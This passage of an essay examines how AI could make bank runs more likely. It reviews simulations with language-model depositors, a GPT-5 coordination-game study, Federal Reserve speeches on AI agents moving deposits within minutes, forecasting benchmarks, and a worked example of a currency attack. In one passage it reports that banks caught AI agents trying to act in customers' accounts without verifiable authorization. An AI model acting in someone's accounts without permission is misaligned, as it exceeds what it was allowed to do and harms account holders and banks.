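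Rajan and Ruaño ran 4,900 combinations of settings and random starting points, as well as full simulations with the language model. More connections among a bank's depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances stayed the same. The risk that trouble at one bank would bring down another rose sharply once the rate of information spillover between them reached about 0.10. In a scenario based on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a regional bank, the simulation reproduced the order in which banks failed in 2023. Uninsured depositors also withdrew much more often than insured ones.

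The match with history is weak evidence because three banks can be ordered in only six ways, and Rajan and Ruaño used data from the crisis to set up the scenario. The language model may also have learned in training how the real run ended. But Rajan and Ruaño also compared its choices with those of people in a laboratory bank-run game and found the same broad patterns. They describe the result as a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast. The simulation contains no central forecaster, but more links among depositors made its runs faster, and a forecast that every depositor reads would link them all at once.

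Simulated depositors are useful only if language models respond to one another somewhat as people do. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models work out what others will do or continue the pattern of past results. Fifty GPT-5 agents each decided whether to join a shared project. An agent's payoff from joining was its private value for the project, plus a bonus for each participant, minus a cost that everyone could see. The cost changed over six rounds. In theory, each cost has one equilibrium number of participants, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

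The table shows how far actual participation typically was from that number, out of 50 agents. The bonus per participant was 0.25 or 0.75.

| How the cost changed | Bonus | Gap without history | Gap with three rounds of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose steadily | 0.25 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Rose steadily | 0.75 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| Jumped, "converging" pattern | 0.25 | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| Jumped, "converging" pattern | 0.75 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
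| Jumped, "diverging" pattern | 0.25 | 17.2 | 3.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly extrapolated, because history helped greatly when costs followed a trend and much less when they jumped about. The last row fits this conclusion poorly, because three rounds of history removed four fifths of the gap even though costs had no steady trend. The stronger result is that the models did worse when their payoffs depended more on one another.

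The game also doesn't test how one self-fulfilling outcome is selected from several, because it has only one. If the agents expect one more participant, the number for whom joining is worthwhile rises by 0.25 or 0.75, and both figures are too small (below one) for a second such outcome to exist. If models do extrapolate in games with several self-fulfilling outcomes, recent history would probably determine which one occurs, and agents that had just seen a run would be quick to expect another.

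In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Federal Reserve governor Cook (2026) describes a more reassuring result from laboratory-style experiments by two Fed economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee. Language models made more rational investment decisions than people did and were less inclined to follow the crowd. That might mean fewer bubbles, since investors who copy others can easily overpay for an asset. But it gives little reason to expect fewer bank runs, because a depositor who joins a run may be acting rationally.

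### AI agents and the speed of runs

Central bankers have begun to worry about depositors who leave such decisions to software. In a speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that AI agents might detect a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs of strain at a bank, and move their owners' deposits automatically (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). A Hong Kong report of the speech adds that a resulting bank run could take minutes, and that about 87 per cent of respondents in the Federal Reserve's financial stability report named AI as a major risk (信報財經新聞, *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提*, 2026).

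The emphasis on deposits is fairly new. *Top Fed official says AI's short-term potential is overhyped* (Fitzgerald, 2025) reports that Barr spoke in February 2025 of herding and market manipulation by AI agents. In a speech that November, *AI and Central Banking*, Barr (2025) warned of collusion and volatility in trading but did not mention bank runs.

Speed matters because the emergency loans and temporary closures that saved many American banks before 1934 would be hard to arrange in a few minutes. Standard & Poor's was also able to correct its mistake about France, but a publisher would have no time to do so if agents acted on its forecast at once.

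Such runs may still be some way off. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical obstacles and to the inertia of depositors, who seldom move their money. *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that American banks are also limiting what agents can do, and Barr said that large banks had caught agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorization that the bank could verify. Inertia may offer less protection than the technical obstacles and the banks' limits, since an agent can move money for people who would never have done so themselves.

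A forecaster also needs to be good enough for people to trust it. In October 2025, the best language model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test had a Brier loss of about 0.10, compared with about 0.08 for top human forecasters (lower is better). If the trend at that time continued, models would match those forecasters around November 2026. ForecastBench measures how well a model predicts events that its forecasts don't affect, so we couldn't infer from even a perfect score which of several self-fulfilling forecasts the model would announce.

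Barr expects the use of AI in trading to be concentrated. Traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could all respond to news in similar ways. Cornand and Heinemann (2005), in *Speculative Attacks with Multiple Sources of Public Information*, show how having more forecasters could make self-fulfilling crises less likely. If people see several public forecasts and disagree about which is the most reliable, they form different estimates, and those differences can leave only one possible outcome.

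When disagreement between forecasters leaves only one self-fulfilling outcome, it may be the bad one. Suppose attacking a currency costs 0.5, one forecaster puts the currency's strength at −0.1 and another at 0.7, and people weight the two forecasts differently, so that their estimates are spread evenly between them. One person in eight puts the strength below zero and attacks whatever the others do. That attack is large enough to break a currency with a strength of 0.125, so people with estimates up to 0.125 attack as well, and the process continues until everyone attacks. If both forecasters had announced 0.3, the average of their forecasts, survival would also have been self-fulfilling. Disagreement would still leave both outcomes possible if the forecasts were 0.3 and 0.7, because nobody would have a reason to attack or stay out regardless of the others.

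Nobody appears to have tested how people respond to one trusted AI forecaster when several outcomes are possible. Laboratory participants had no reason to trust the random forecasts, and the language-model depositors received no forecasts. An experimenter could let a forecaster build a good record in rounds where only one outcome is possible. In later rounds, where either collapse or survival could come true, the forecaster could predict collapse to some groups and survival to others. Other groups could hear the same predictions from a forecaster with no record, and comparing the groups would show how much of the forecaster's influence came from having been right before.
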